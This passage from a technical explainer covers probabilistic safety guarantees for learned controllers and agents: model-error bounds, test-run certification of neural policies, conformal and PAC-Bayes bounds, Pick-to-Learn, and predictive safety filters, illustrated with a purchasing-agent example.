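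A *neural ensemble* consists of several networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Each network predicts a mean and a variance. The average variance estimates the noise, and the spread of the means estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. This spread can be small even when all the networks are wrong. For example, if no bill in the training data includes a holiday surcharge, every network may confidently predict that there is none.

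Schoellig and colleagues compare the guarantees that control engineers have obtained with each family. Their entries are representative examples, not a complete list.

| Learned model | How it states its error | Guarantees with a suitable controller |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Bounds or ellipsoids around the coefficients | Robust stability; robust or probabilistic constraint satisfaction |
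| Bayesian linear regression | Posterior over the coefficients | Probabilistic constraint satisfaction or worst-case bounds |
| Gaussian process | Posterior over functions | Probabilistic constraint satisfaction; stability; worst-case safety |
| Neural network | Bounds from the network's regularity; sometimes approximate Bayesian estimates | Stability |
| Model-based reinforcement learning | For example, an ensemble | Safety through added barrier functions, safety filters or limits on expected cost |

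For neural networks, the comparison lists stability but no constraint satisfaction.

*Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* (Nuchkrua and Boonto, 2026) puts a neural model inside a chance-constrained MPC controller. The controller widens its safety margin in proportion to the model's "surprise", the negative logarithm of the probability the model had given to the latest observation. This helps only after an error appears in the observations. The safety guarantee also depends on the model's own predictive distribution, so it is invalid if that distribution is wrong. The proof requires a margin of only one predicted standard deviation, which covers a one-sided Gaussian error 84% of the time, whereas limiting the probability of a violation to 5% requires 1.645 standard deviations.

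### Chained predictions

These models predict one step. To plan ten steps ahead, the planner feeds each prediction back in as the next input, and the errors accumulate. *Lipschitz continuity* gives a worst-case limit. If two states a distance d apart lead to next states at most Ld apart, and each prediction is wrong by at most e, the total error after H steps is at most

e(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)).

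*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) uses a sum of this form. After 20 steps, the sum is about 5e for L = 0.8, 20e for L = 1 and 187e for L = 1.2. Feedback that pulls the system back towards its plan lowers the effective L, so many controllers include this feedback in their predictions.

When the input to a nonlinear probabilistic model is uncertain, its output is no longer Gaussian, so planners approximate it, for instance by treating the model as linear around the predicted mean. Many planners also treat the model's error at each step as independent, which Schoellig and colleagues list among the common simplifications. For the price list, this means treating one persistent error as a new, independent error at each purchase. With 50 bills and 1,000 purchases, the planner would compute a standard deviation of 31.9 for the total instead of the correct 145.

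### From one-step error to the risk of a whole run

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Suppose that, wherever the agent goes, the model's distribution for the next state is within a distance η of the true one. Write p for the true probabilities and q for the model's, h for the history so far and s for the next state. The policy is the same in both cases, so its own choices add no difference. For a history followed by one more state,

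p(h)p(s|h) − q(h)q(s|h) = p(h)[p(s|h) − q(s|h)] + [p(h) − q(h)]q(s|h).

Take absolute values, add them up over all h and s, and halve the result. The left-hand side becomes D_t, the distance between the true and predicted distributions of the first t steps. The first term on the right becomes an average of one-step distances, which is at most η. The second becomes D_{t−1}, because the probabilities q(s|h) sum to 1. So D_t ≤ D_{t−1} + η. If both start from the same state, D_0 = 0 and D_T ≤ Tη. A violation at any time during the run is a single event, and therefore

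true violation probability ≤ the model's violation probability + Tη.

If a 100-step run has a 1% risk under the learned model and η is 0.1% per step, the true risk is at most 1% + 100 × 0.1% = 11%. As with any simulator, drawing more scenarios from the model does not reduce the 10% added for model error.

*Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems* (Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain, 2026) proves the bound this way for a policy trained on a simplified model. *RECREG* (2026), a method for overriding unsafe actions in reinforcement learning, uses the bound in reverse, requiring a one-step error of at most ε′/H for a risk estimate to be accurate to within ε′ over H steps. In the example above, a true risk of 5% requires η ≤ 0.04%.

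The bound can hardly be improved if only η is known. Suppose the model omits a real 0.1% chance of disaster at every step. The true risk over 100 steps is then 1 − 0.99 × 0.999¹⁰⁰, or 10.4%.

When small errors are spread evenly over a run, the bound is much too high. If the price list is off by 0.1 per purchase, η is 4%, and the bound on the risk for ten purchases is 5% + 40% = 45%, but the agent overdraws in only 9.2% of runs. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is close to what many training methods minimise, gives a tighter bound. *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* (2024) converts it to total variation with Pinsker's inequality, by which the total variation is at most the square root of half the divergence. Here the divergence is 0.005 per purchase and 0.05 for the run, so the whole-run distance is at most 16%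 instead of 40%.

Finding η is the hard part. Even for Gaussian noise of known variance, η = 0.1% requires knowing the mean to within 0.25% of a standard deviation, which takes about 160,000 observations. Rabiei and colleagues can avoid this because they know the source of their mismatch. Their policy commands a drone's tilt angle as if the drone adopted it at once, but a low-level controller tracks the command imperfectly. They bound η by a constant times the tracking error.

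They trained the policy with a 2.5% failure tolerance and ran it from 100 starting points with each of many controller settings. Failures occurred only with slow, weakly damped controllers, which also had the worst tracking. This result supports the link between tracking and safety but does not test the numerical bound. The equations they give for the simulation contain no noise, and without noise any difference in the next state, however small, makes the total variation distance 1.

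### A Gaussian-process controller that learns while it runs

*A robust and adaptive MPC formulation for Gaussian process models* (Dubied, Lahr and colleagues, July 2025) presents a controller that updates its model during operation and still guarantees that its constraints hold over the whole run. The dynamics have a known part, an unknown function g and a disturbance that stays within known bounds. The controller learns g with a Gaussian process.

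The method rests on a band around the posterior mean. With probability at least 1 − p, the true g lies within b times the posterior standard deviation at every point and after every update, where

b = B + (R/λ)√(D + 2 ln(1/p)).

R describes the size of the measurement noise, λ is a setting of the regression, and D depends on where the data lie. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of g, which measures how large and rough g is under the chosen kernel. Making p small increases b only a little, because p appears in a logarithm under a square root. Any increase in B raises b directly.

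The planner then surrounds its nominal path with a tube that must contain the real one. The tube's size r changes at the rate

−(ρ − L)r + Gw + E.

Here ρ is the rate at which feedback draws neighbouring paths together, and L limits how fast the unknown function can drive them apart. The band has half-width w at the planned state, so Gw is the contribution from uncertainty about the function, and E is the contribution from the disturbance. If w stays constant and ρ exceeds L, the tube's size settles at (Gw + E)/(ρ − L). Learning reduces w but does not change E.

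A new measurement can break this scheme. It usually narrows the band but also moves it, so the new band may extend outside the old one and rule out a plan that was acceptable before the measurement. Dubied and colleagues therefore keep several of the earlier models and use only the region where all their bands overlap, which can never grow. They also let the planner use any weighted combination of the models' means as its nominal prediction, so the old plan always remains available.

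They prove that if the first planning problem has a solution, then with probability at least 1 − p, all later ones do too, the constraints hold at all times, and the planned path converges to its target. The controller plans for the worst-case disturbance, so there are no violations if the band is right. This makes p a confidence failure β, not a violation level.

The proof requires a valid B, known limits on the slope of g, a bounded disturbance, and feedback that makes neighbouring paths converge at a known rate. For some nonlinear systems, the design procedure cannot find such feedback.

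In the test, a simulated drone flew low over a hill, and its controller had to learn how the ground changed the lift. The controller started with 52 measurements. Learning in flight brought the drone to its target region 6% sooner and cut the tracking cost by 9%. An older method's tube grew so fast that the computation failed after about one second of prediction, while the new tube stayed bounded. Each iteration of the optimiser took 89 milliseconds on a laptop, so only one fit in each 150-millisecond control interval.

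The simulation did not use the constants the proof requires. It set b to 3.0, as other such controllers do, and took the slope limits from the true function, which a designer would not know in practice.

### A reactor that learns from batch to batch

In *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Tan, Mitsos and Cramer (2026) tested how much a safety margin for uncertainty about the dynamics helps when data are scarce. Their simulated reactor turns monomer into polymer over two hours, in a reaction that gives off a lot of heat. The temperature must stay within 2°C of 90°C, and the temperature the reactor could reach if all cooling failed must not exceed 109°C. The controller starts with data from a single batch run by a simple conventional controller, and updates its Gaussian processes after each of ten batches. The only randomness is measurement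 noise, so nearly all the early risk comes from uncertainty about the dynamics.

One version of the controller applied the limits to the predicted means, and the other used 95% chance constraints with the usual Gaussian margin. Neither broke a limit when the target was 90°C, because that temperature is in the middle of the permitted range.

The difference appeared when the goal was to make as much polymer as possible, which pushes the temperature to its upper limit. In the first batch, the version with mean constraints severely violated both limits. The version with chance constraints had no violations in 20 simulations. It stayed close to the conditions it had data for and made less polymer.

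Over the next few batches, the mean-constrained controller kept producing large violations, even though its data now included the actions that had caused the earlier ones. Violations under the chance constraints were one to two orders of magnitude smaller. Both controllers stabilized around the seventh batch, and their output was then close to that of a controller with a perfect model.

This is good evidence for the margin, but it does not establish a 95% guarantee. Tan and colleagues let the controller violate the constraints with a penalty, because otherwise the planning problem sometimes had no solution. The 95% also applies to each predicted step separately, not to a whole batch of 144 steps. At 95% confidence, 20 clean first batches are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14% per batch.

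### When the true function does not fit

All these margins assume that the true function suits the chosen basis or kernel. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car driving over wavy ground whose height has been measured everywhere except in one gap. Bayesian linear regression with the right periodic basis functions predicts the height correctly even inside the gap. A Gaussian process without that periodic structure reasonably gives a wide error band there. With a wrong basis or badly chosen kernel settings, either method can give a wrong prediction with a narrow error band and no sign in its output of the mistake.

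The most detailed criticism comes from work on tuning controllers by experiment. SafeOpt, an algorithm from 2015, tries out settings on a real machine and uses a Gaussian process to avoid those that might perform below a safety threshold. Researchers have applied it and its variants to robots and deep brain stimulation. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) point out that SafeOpt's guarantee concerns one fixed, unknown function, whereas the posterior of a Gaussian process describes functions drawn at random from the prior. The multiplier b accounts for this difference. As far as they know, every implementation had replaced the proved multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, and so had lost the guarantee. In their experiments, the resulting bands could miss the true function significantly even in fairly benign cases.

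That part is easy to fix, because newer formulas for the multiplier often give values not much larger than the rules of thumb, but the formulas need B. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) argues that nobody can currently derive such a limit from the knowledge engineers usually have. In the paper's experiments, setting B too small led to significant safety violations. The paper concludes that SafeOpt-type algorithms cannot currently ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on B.

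An alternative, LoSBO, bases safety only on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise. If performance can change by at most L per unit of distance, a good result at one setting guarantees a minimum performance at the settings around it. The Gaussian process is used only to choose what to try next, so errors in it make the search less efficient but don't affect safety.

Other researchers have tried to estimate B from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this because a guess that is too high makes the algorithm overcautious, and one that is too low makes it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) objects that a Lipschitz constant is about as hard to estimate as the norm, and proves safety for a method that deliberately overestimates the norm. The objection is fair when the constant has to come from data, since the steepest slope in a sample is only a lower bound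 on the steepest slope overall, but it is weaker when the constant can be derived from physics, as it sometimes can for a machine.

*Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) explains why finite data generally give only an underestimate of a function's RKHS norm. The usual curve through the measured points is the one with the smallest norm, but the true function may have a spike between two points. The paper extrapolates from how quickly the fit improves as points are added. No such method can work from data alone, because some function with a larger norm always fits the same points. Any proof must therefore assume something else about the function, and for a drone or a reactor that assumption can at least be based on physics.

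### Web pages, software and people

For a software agent, even deciding what η should measure is hard. A model that predicts the exact wording of a supplier's next email has an η close to 1, because almost every email will be worded differently from the prediction. The company doesn't care about the wording, so it could apply the bound to a short summary, such as the balance, the supplier and whether a purchase has gone through. That makes η much smaller, but a supplier may behave differently after a dispute that the summary doesn't record. How often disputes happen depends on the policy, so the company would have to measure η again for each new policy.

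People and software also respond to the agent. A supplier who notices that the agent accepts any overrun below 3 may start adding 2.9 to every bill. Earlier bills would not show this behavior, and assuming a particular kernel or Lipschitz constant for the dynamics does not rule it out.

None of the studies above measures η for such an agent, but a rough calculation shows how much real data the company would need to bound it. Suppose a run has 1,000 steps and the company wants a total risk of 5%. Even if the model predicts zero risk, η can be at most 0.005%. To rule out a single unmodelled event of that probability at β = 10⁻⁶, the company needs about 276,000 independent real steps without the event. By the scenario theorem, 270 complete real runs (270,000 steps) without a violation would certify the same 5% without a model.

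A learned model built without physical knowledge barely reduces the real experience needed to check one finished policy. It is more useful earlier, when the agent is comparing thousands of possible plans and it is impractical for the company to try each one.

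## Certifying a neural network policy from test runs

Suppose the company has finished comparing plans and has trained a neural network with a million weights to choose the size of each purchase from the balance and the past bills. The company still wants at most a 5% chance of an overdraft in any run, and it must check whether the network meets this limit.

The scenario theorem doesn't apply here, because the network's output is not a convex function of its weights. Even if the company ignored this and counted every weight as a decision variable, the simple rule for the number of scenarios would require just over 40 million runs at ε = 5%, and the exact sum about 20 million. Nearly all of these runs are needed only because the million weights can be fitted to the sample. If the company freezes the weights before it collects the runs, it can't fit them to the sample, so it needs far fewer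 runs.

### Testing a frozen policy

If the frozen network overdraws in more than a fraction ε of runs, the chance that it passes N independent test runs without an overdraft is less than (1 − ε)^N. The company can make this chance at most β by choosing

N ≥ ln(1/β) / ln(1/(1 − ε)) ≈ ln(1/β)/ε.

If all N test runs finish without a violation, a tester can claim with confidence 1 − β that the policy's risk of violation is at most ε. *Safe and Near-Optimal Policy Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2019) uses this rule to check neural networks, and the rule does not depend on the number of weights.

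At β = 1%, the rule requires 90 clean runs for ε = 5%, about 4,600 for ε = 0.1%, and 4.6 million for one in a million. At one run a day, 4,600 runs take more than twelve years. Certifying a low limit therefore usually requires a simulator, and the certificate then covers only simulated runs.

The zero-failure rule also rejects many good policies. A network with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the 0.1% limit, gets through 4,600 runs without a failure only one time in ten. The company can allow some failures if it does more runs. With k failures in N runs, the upper limit on the risk is the value of ε that solves

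Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(N, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^{N−j} = β.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true rate is ε. *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes this binomial bound as the tightest available for a held-out test. At β = 1%, the bound on the failure rate is 0.46% after 1,000 runs with no failures and 1.3% after 1,000 runs with five. A network with a true failure rate of 0.02% passes the zero-failure test for ε = 0.1% about 40% of the time. A test of 13,100 runs that allows up to five failures certifies the same limit, and this network passes it 95% of the time.

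The company has to fix the number of runs in advance, because the formula does not hold if testing stops as soon as the results look good enough. It also has to keep the test runs out of training. If the network fails and the company retrains it, the new version needs new runs, and β has to be divided among all the attempts at a certificate. If the company tests twenty unsafe networks at the full β = 1% each, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 18%.

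### What a clean record covers

Each test is a complete run, so it includes the network's responses to events along the way. The tests therefore give a closed-loop guarantee on the probability of at least one overdraft in ten purchases.

However, the guarantee applies to the average risk over the population of runs from which the company drew its tests. Suppose 1% of runs involve a supplier who bills in a foreign currency, and the network overdraws in every one of them. The network can still have a valid certificate for ε = 5%, but a manager about to approve a run with that supplier faces a 100% risk of an overdraft. To detect this, the company would have to test such runs separately, and certifying each group at ε = 5% and β = 1% requires 90 clean runs from that group.

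A certificate also applies only to the weights that were tested. Further training may change the network's behaviour in ways the old tests did not cover, even if its average performance improves.

The guarantee does not hold against an opponent who can choose the circumstances. For example, one sequence of bills might make the network spend everything but occur by chance only once in a million runs. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, which would hardly matter if suppliers were honest, but a supplier who discovered the sequence could send it every time.

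### Conformal calibration

*Conformal calibration* uses the data to find a limit that the frozen policy meets, whereas a pass-or-fail test uses a limit set in advance. The designer gives each run a score, such as the largest overdraft during the run, with a positive balance counting as a negative overdraft. The company scores 500 runs that it did not use in training and sorts the results. If a new run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the 25th highest calibration score with probability at most 25/501, or just under 5%.

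This basic guarantee averages over the draw of the calibration runs as well as the new run. For about 47% of possible calibration sets, the true rate at which new runs exceed the 25th highest score is above 5%. A company that wants a limit for its own calibration set can use the binomial formula again. If it picks the k-th smallest of n scores, the probability that a new score is higher is at most the ε that solves

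Σ_{j=0}^{n−k} C(n, j) ε^j (1 − ε)^{n−j} = β.

With 500 runs and β = 1%, the company must use the 14th highest score to get ε = 5%. If that score is an overdraft of 3, a credit line of 3 covers at least 95% of runs. If the score is zero or below, the network already meets the original limit. The company has to choose the rank before it sees the scores. Choosing the highest score gives the zero-failure rule.

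### PAC-Bayes bounds

Both methods above set aside runs that could have improved the policy. Paccagnan and colleagues illustrate this tradeoff with a classifier for handwritten digits. The classifier makes more errors when less of the data is used for training, and the bound gets looser when less is used for testing.

*PAC-Bayes* methods (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") can train and certify with the same data. They certify a distribution over policies instead of a single one. Before seeing the data, the designer chooses a prior distribution P over the possible weights. Training then produces another distribution, Q. A well-known version of the bound, due to David McAllester, holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − β:

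average risk under Q ≤ average failure rate in the data + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√N/β)) / 2N ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. With 10,000 runs and β = 1%, the square root adds 2.2 percentage points if Q equals P, 5.5 points if the divergence is 50, and 50 points if it is 5,000. The number of weights doesn't appear in this formula either, but training a large network from an uninformative prior can make the divergence very large. Designers often address this by training the prior on part of the data, which brings back the data split the method was supposed to avoid.

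A low average risk over Q also doesn't rule out a bad policy. If the average risk is 2%, one network in fifty might fail every time while the others never do. The certificate is valid for an agent that draws new weights from Q before every run, but a company that draws once and keeps the result may have drawn the bad network. Some versions of the bound cover a single random draw, but they add extra error terms.

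### Pick-to-Learn

Pick-to-Learn certifies one policy and uses nearly all the data for both training and certification. It works with any training algorithm and needs a way to rank failures by how bad they are. Applied to the purchasing agent, it goes as follows:

1. Start with an initial network and an empty training list.
2. Try the current network on all the recorded runs that are not on the list.
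3. If it handles all of them without an overdraft, stop.
4. Otherwise, move the run with the worst overdraft to the list, retrain the network on the list, and go back to step 2.

The recorded runs here are sequences of random events, such as price changes, so the designer can replay them with each new network. This assumes that the suppliers' prices don't depend on what the agent buys.

The bound is determined by k, the number of runs on the final list. If the company deleted any of the runs that were never added to the list and started again, the worst-handled run at every step would be the same as before, because that run was on the list. The procedure would therefore build the same list and the same network. The other N − k runs influenced the outcome only by passing, so they resemble a held-out test.

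The procedure chose which N − k runs to leave out of training, so they aren't quite a held-out test. If someone had fixed the k training runs in advance, a network with a risk above ε would pass the remaining N − k with probability at most (1 − ε)^{N−k}. There are C(N, k) ways to choose the training runs, so by Boole's inequality the probability that any choice produces an unsafe network that passes is at most C(N, k)(1 − ε)^{N−k}. When k is small, there are few possible choices and many runs left for testing.

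With 1,000 runs, k = 20 and β = 1%, this simple argument limits the risk to 10.4% after β is divided among the possible values of k. Paccagnan and colleagues use a sharper result that relies on the procedure picking only one list from any given data. Its formula is the wait-and-judge bound from the scenario approach, where k is now the number of training runs, and it limits the risk to 3.9%. If the designer stops early while some of the remaining runs still fail, the same formula holds with those failures added to k.

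The certificate is still much weaker than one from a separate test, because the procedure searches the data for difficult runs to learn from. For a network frozen in advance, 980 clean runs would certify a risk of 0.47%. Accepting the weaker certificate can make sense when each run is expensive. When a simulator can produce another 980 runs overnight, the company should freeze the finished network and test it on those.

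| Method | What it certifies | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | The failure rate of one frozen policy | Runs not used in training |
| Conformal calibration | A threshold that one frozen policy rarely exceeds | Runs not used in training |
| PAC-Bayes | The average failure rate over a distribution of policies | The training runs, often with some set aside for the prior |
| Pick-to-Learn | The failure rate of the one policy it returns | The training runs, often with a few set aside for the initial policy |

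### How Pick-to-Learn compares in experiments

Paccagnan and colleagues compared Pick-to-Learn with conformal calibration and a held-out test on a standard problem, predicting the final state of a simulated oscillator with a random starting state. Each method used 2,000 final states to draw a region meant to contain nearly all future ones. A smaller region is more useful because it leaves a planner less space to avoid. At β = 1%, Pick-to-Learn certified on average that at most 3.4% of new final states would fall outside its region. The researchers then matched the other methods to this risk limit and let each use the best of nine ways to split the data. Typical regions had an area of 0.36 for Pick-to-Learn and 0.41 for both alternatives. Across 20,000 repetitions of the experiment, the Pick-to-Learn regions also missed fewer new states.

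The comparison with PAC-Bayes used an optimal-control problem with one state variable and a policy with only two adjustable numbers. A run failed if its total cost exceeded 4. The table gives averages over 10,000 repetitions of 128 runs each, at β = 1%.

| | Pick-to-Learn | PAC-Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Certified limit on the failure rate | 29.4% | 35.3% |
| Actual failure rate | 16.4% | 17.9% |

Pick-to-Learn did better on both measures, even though its training minimised the average cost while the PAC-Bayes method minimised a bound on the failure rate. The paper's comparison did not include a held-out test, which would probably have been competitive. If the company trained on 64 of the 128 runs and got a policy with the same actual failure rate, testing it on the other 64 would typically certify a limit of about 30%.

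Paccagnan and colleagues also trained a neural network policy to steer two robots through a narrow gap without colliding, and certified it. An earlier PAC-Bayes study used the same robots but included no risk bounds for them, which they attribute to the amount of computation required.

In another experiment, a drone had to reach a target in gusty wind without entering forbidden areas. The conventional method divides the space of positions and speeds into cells, estimates the probability of moving between them, and surrounds each estimate with an interval wide enough to contain the true probability with high confidence. It then finds the policy with the best worst-case chance of success. With 50 recorded gust sequences, this method certified a success rate of 38% on average. Pick-to-Learn used the same planning method with narrower intervals and certified 64%. It could use narrower intervals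 because its certificate is based on how the policy handles the recorded sequences. If the model is wrong, the policy may be poor, but the certificate remains valid.

*Certified Stochastic Control via Covariance Steering with Pick-to-Learn* (Kong, Donovan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a simulated spacecraft landing under uncertain gravity. Covariance steering uses a simplified linear model to plan both the average path and the spread around it. On its own, with a total risk limit of 5%, the plan failed in 9.6% of 1,000 runs in a more detailed simulator. In the combined method, Pick-to-Learn repeatedly finds the simulated landing with the most violations and tightens the planner's limits accordingly. After 600 simulated landings, it certified a failure rate of at most 4.9% at β = 0.1%, and the new policy failed in 3.1% of the 1,000 test runs. This policy is a planned thrust with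 linear corrections, not a neural network, but the proof does not depend on the type of policy.

The designer must fix the rule for tightening the limits before the certification data arrive. If the designer tries several rules on the same landings and keeps the best, the list no longer accounts for all of the data's influence on the policy. The experiment also added landings in batches of 100 and stopped at the first certificate below 5%. Since it could have stopped at any of the six batches, a cautious reader should multiply β by six, to 0.6%.

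### Networks that imitate a planner

MPC often runs too slowly on cheap hardware. Engineers can instead solve the planning problem offline for many situations and train a network to reproduce the solutions. Zhang and colleagues did this for a car's chassis control and computed decisions up to 100 times faster. According to Schoellig and colleagues, few such networks have run on real hardware, although examples exist in power electronics, robotics and production car electronics.

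Zhang and colleagues tested their network with the zero-failure rule, but each test was a single situation drawn from a distribution they had chosen, not a complete drive. During a drive, the network's actions influence which situations come next. A network that fails in only 0.1% of the sampled situations might therefore still steer the car into a situation where it fails on every drive.

They therefore added a check that runs before each action. The model is known and linear, so the computer can directly check whether the network's plan meets the constraints. A second network estimates a lower limit on the best achievable cost. If the plan breaks a constraint, or its cost exceeds this limit by too much, a backup controller takes over. The sampled certificate bounds how often plans fail the check in situations drawn from the chosen distribution.

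Wang, Margellos and Cannon (2026), in *Stability Certification for Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, faced the same problem with nonlinear systems. They prove that an imitating controller keeps the system within a given region, and eventually near its target, if everywhere in the region the controller's plans satisfy the constraints and their cost is close enough to the optimum. They use sampled states to show with high confidence that the cost condition holds for most of the region. They point out that this does not prove stability, because the system may pass through the rest of the region.

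Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, close this gap by limiting the network's error in every relevant state. They first design a robust MPC controller that tolerates any error in its actions up to a chosen size. They then make sure that the network's imitation error stays below that size, using the training data and limits on how fast the two controllers' outputs can change. Suppose every state lies within a distance r of a training point, the error at the training points is at most e, and the outputs of the MPC controller and the network change by at most L₁ and L₂ per unit of distance. The error anywhere is then at most

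e + (L₁ + L₂)r.

If this error is small enough, the network inherits the robust controller's constraint and stability guarantees in every state from which the planning problem has a solution. These guarantees involve no ε or β, but the method needs a correct model and a lot of training data. The example is a chemical reactor with four state variables. A grid with 100 values for each variable would have 100 million points, and each additional variable would multiply that by 100.

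An earlier version of this approach, which Alsmeier and colleagues review, used random test states and Hoeffding's inequality to check the error. After N tests, the inequality gives an upper bound on the true failure rate equal to the observed rate plus √(ln(1/β)/(2N)). At β = 1%, certifying a failure rate of at most 0.1% requires 2.3 million tests without a failure, compared with 4,600 for the binomial bound.

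### Neural certificates

A *neural certificate* is a second network whose output proves that the policy is safe. Kong, Escobar and colleagues (2026), in *Training with Hard Constraints*, train such networks for systems described by stochastic differential equations, which combine a known average motion with continuous random noise. The certificate assigns a number V to every state. It must satisfy four conditions:

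- V is never negative.
- V is at most 1 at every permitted starting state.
- V is at least some larger number M at every unsafe state.
- Until the system reaches its goal or an unsafe state, V decreases on average.

V starts at 1 or below and falls on average, so the probability that it ever reaches M is at most 1/M. The probability that the system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe state is therefore at least 1 − 1/M. For a 95% guarantee, M must be at least 20.

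These conditions are hard to check because they must hold at infinitely many states. The paper's method divides the state space into cells and computes bounds on V and its average rate of change over each cell. It trains the network to remove any violations these bounds allow, and splits the cells where violations remain. Once none are left, the conditions hold everywhere. For one family of test systems, this took 14 seconds and about 600 cells in two dimensions, but 32 hours and 342,000 cells in five. The method can also train the policy and its certificate together. For a simplified model of a tilt-rotor aircraft with three state variables, this took 23 hours and proved a success rate of at least 95%.

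A faster version checks the conditions only at sampled states. It adjusts only the weights of the certificate network's last layer, which makes the problem a linear program, so the scenario theorem applies. With a million samples, a ten-dimensional example took about a minute and a half. At β = 10⁻⁹, the conditions held everywhere except possibly in a region containing at most 0.013% of the sampling distribution. The probability of failure could still exceed 0.013%, because the bound of 1 − 1/M may be false if the conditions fail in that region.

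All of this requires the correct equations for the motion and the noise. Anyone who has them can also simulate the system, and 405 simulated runs without a failure would certify a 95% success rate at β = 10⁻⁹ without any cells. But that rate would be an average over randomly chosen starting states, whereas the complete certificate guarantees 95% from every permitted starting state.

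## Safety filters that override an untrusted policy

Every time the company retrains its network, it needs a new certificate. It can avoid this by leaving the network uncertified and instead certifying a safety filter, a smaller component that checks each action before the agent carries it out. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025) divides such a filter into three parts. The *monitor* checks whether a proposed action is safe. The *fallback policy* supplies another action if it isn't. The *intervention rule* selects between the two, usually by allowing the proposed action whenever the monitor finds it safe. Any proof then covers only the filter, so the company can replace the network, or let a person propose the actions, without a new proof.

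### Safe now and safe later

The monitor has to look further ahead than the next state. Schoellig and colleagues point out that some states satisfy every constraint but make a later violation unavoidable. Suppose the purchasing agent has 45 left and four more purchases to make, each costing at least 8, and ignore overruns. If the network proposes to spend 22, the balance will be 23, which is still within budget. But the other three purchases will cost at least 24, so the agent is certain to overdraw. The most it can safely spend now is 21.

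A set of states is *control invariant* if, from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. For the purchasing agent, the states where the balance is at least 8 times the number of purchases left form one such set. A safety filter keeps the system inside a control invariant set.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability computes the largest such set in advance, usually on a grid, so the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables. A *control barrier function* is a formula that is nonnegative on a safe set, and the filter limits how fast any action may reduce its value. Checking this limit takes little computation, but a suitable formula is hard to find for nonlinear systems and generally covers only part of the largest safe set. A *predictive safety filter* plans a way to safety at every step instead of computing a large set.

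### How a predictive safety filter works

In the version by Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, the designer first supplies a small terminal set in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The filter then repeats these steps:

1. Take the action that the network proposes.
2. Use the model to search for a plan of N steps that respects every constraint and ends in the terminal set. Among such plans, choose the one whose first action is closest to the proposed action.
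3. Carry out that first action. If the proposed action is safe, the two are the same, and the filter has changed nothing.
4. If no such plan exists, follow the rest of the last plan that did. When that plan ends, the system is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over.

If the network proposes to spend 22, the filter spends 21 and keeps "buy the minimum three times" as its plan. A simpler variant, *model predictive shielding*, simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching for a plan. It needs less computation, but it rejects an action whenever that policy can't recover, even if another policy could.

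When the model is exact, the first plan respects the constraints and ends in the terminal set. After one step, the rest of that plan still does, so the filter always has either a new plan or the remainder of an old one. This argument does not depend on what the network proposes, so the guarantee holds even if the proposals are chosen to cause a violation.

With a learned model, the real state drifts away from the plan. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the constraints along the plan, by a fraction

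m(1 − ρ^(i/2)) / (1 − √ρ)

at the i-th predicted step, where m is the allowance for one step of model error and ρ, which is below 1, describes how quickly feedback removes old errors. The plan must also stay where the model's stated uncertainty is small. They prove that for every m there is some limit on the model error that makes the filter safe. If the true error stays below this limit at all times with probability at least p, and a plan exists at the start, then the constraints hold at all times with probability at least p. The system in this theorem has unknown parameters but no noise, so 1 − p is a confidence failure β and not a violation level.

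The researchers tested the filter on a simulated pendulum that had to learn to swing up to 180° without passing 185°. The terminal set contained slow movements near the hanging position, so the filter let the pendulum rise only if the filter could bring it back down. With m = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99, the limits shrink by about 36% by the 19th predicted step. The pendulum was upright after eight attempts, or 30 seconds of motion, without breaking the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. Without the filter, the same policy broke the limits. This single demonstration doesn't test a stated probability. The researchers chose the margin by trial simulations and used one standard deviation as the size of the model error.

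The guarantee depends on the model being as accurate as assumed, and Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* that even minor deviations from the assumptions can make the filter fail. An unexpected error can push the system to a state from which neither a new plan nor the old one works. They add a second planning problem with soft constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works. The system may violate constraints on the way.

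In the purchasing example with Gaussian overruns, the filter can permit a purchase only if buying the minimum afterwards keeps the probability of an overdraft at or below 5%. The four remaining overruns have a total standard deviation of 2, so the largest permitted purchase falls from 21 to 17.7. As with replanning, reapplying this limit at each step doesn't keep the risk over the whole run at or below 5%.

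### A learned filter for language-model agents

A predictive safety filter needs a dynamics model that a solver can search, and nobody has such a model for a web shop described in text. Pandya and colleagues instead train a filter, called ReGuard, on simulated outcomes. They presented it at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

The designer defines a margin ℓ that is positive while the system is safe and negative once it has failed. For a shopping agent, ℓ is the budget minus the total price of the cart. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. The *safety value function* is

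V = the maximum over policies of the minimum over time of ℓ.

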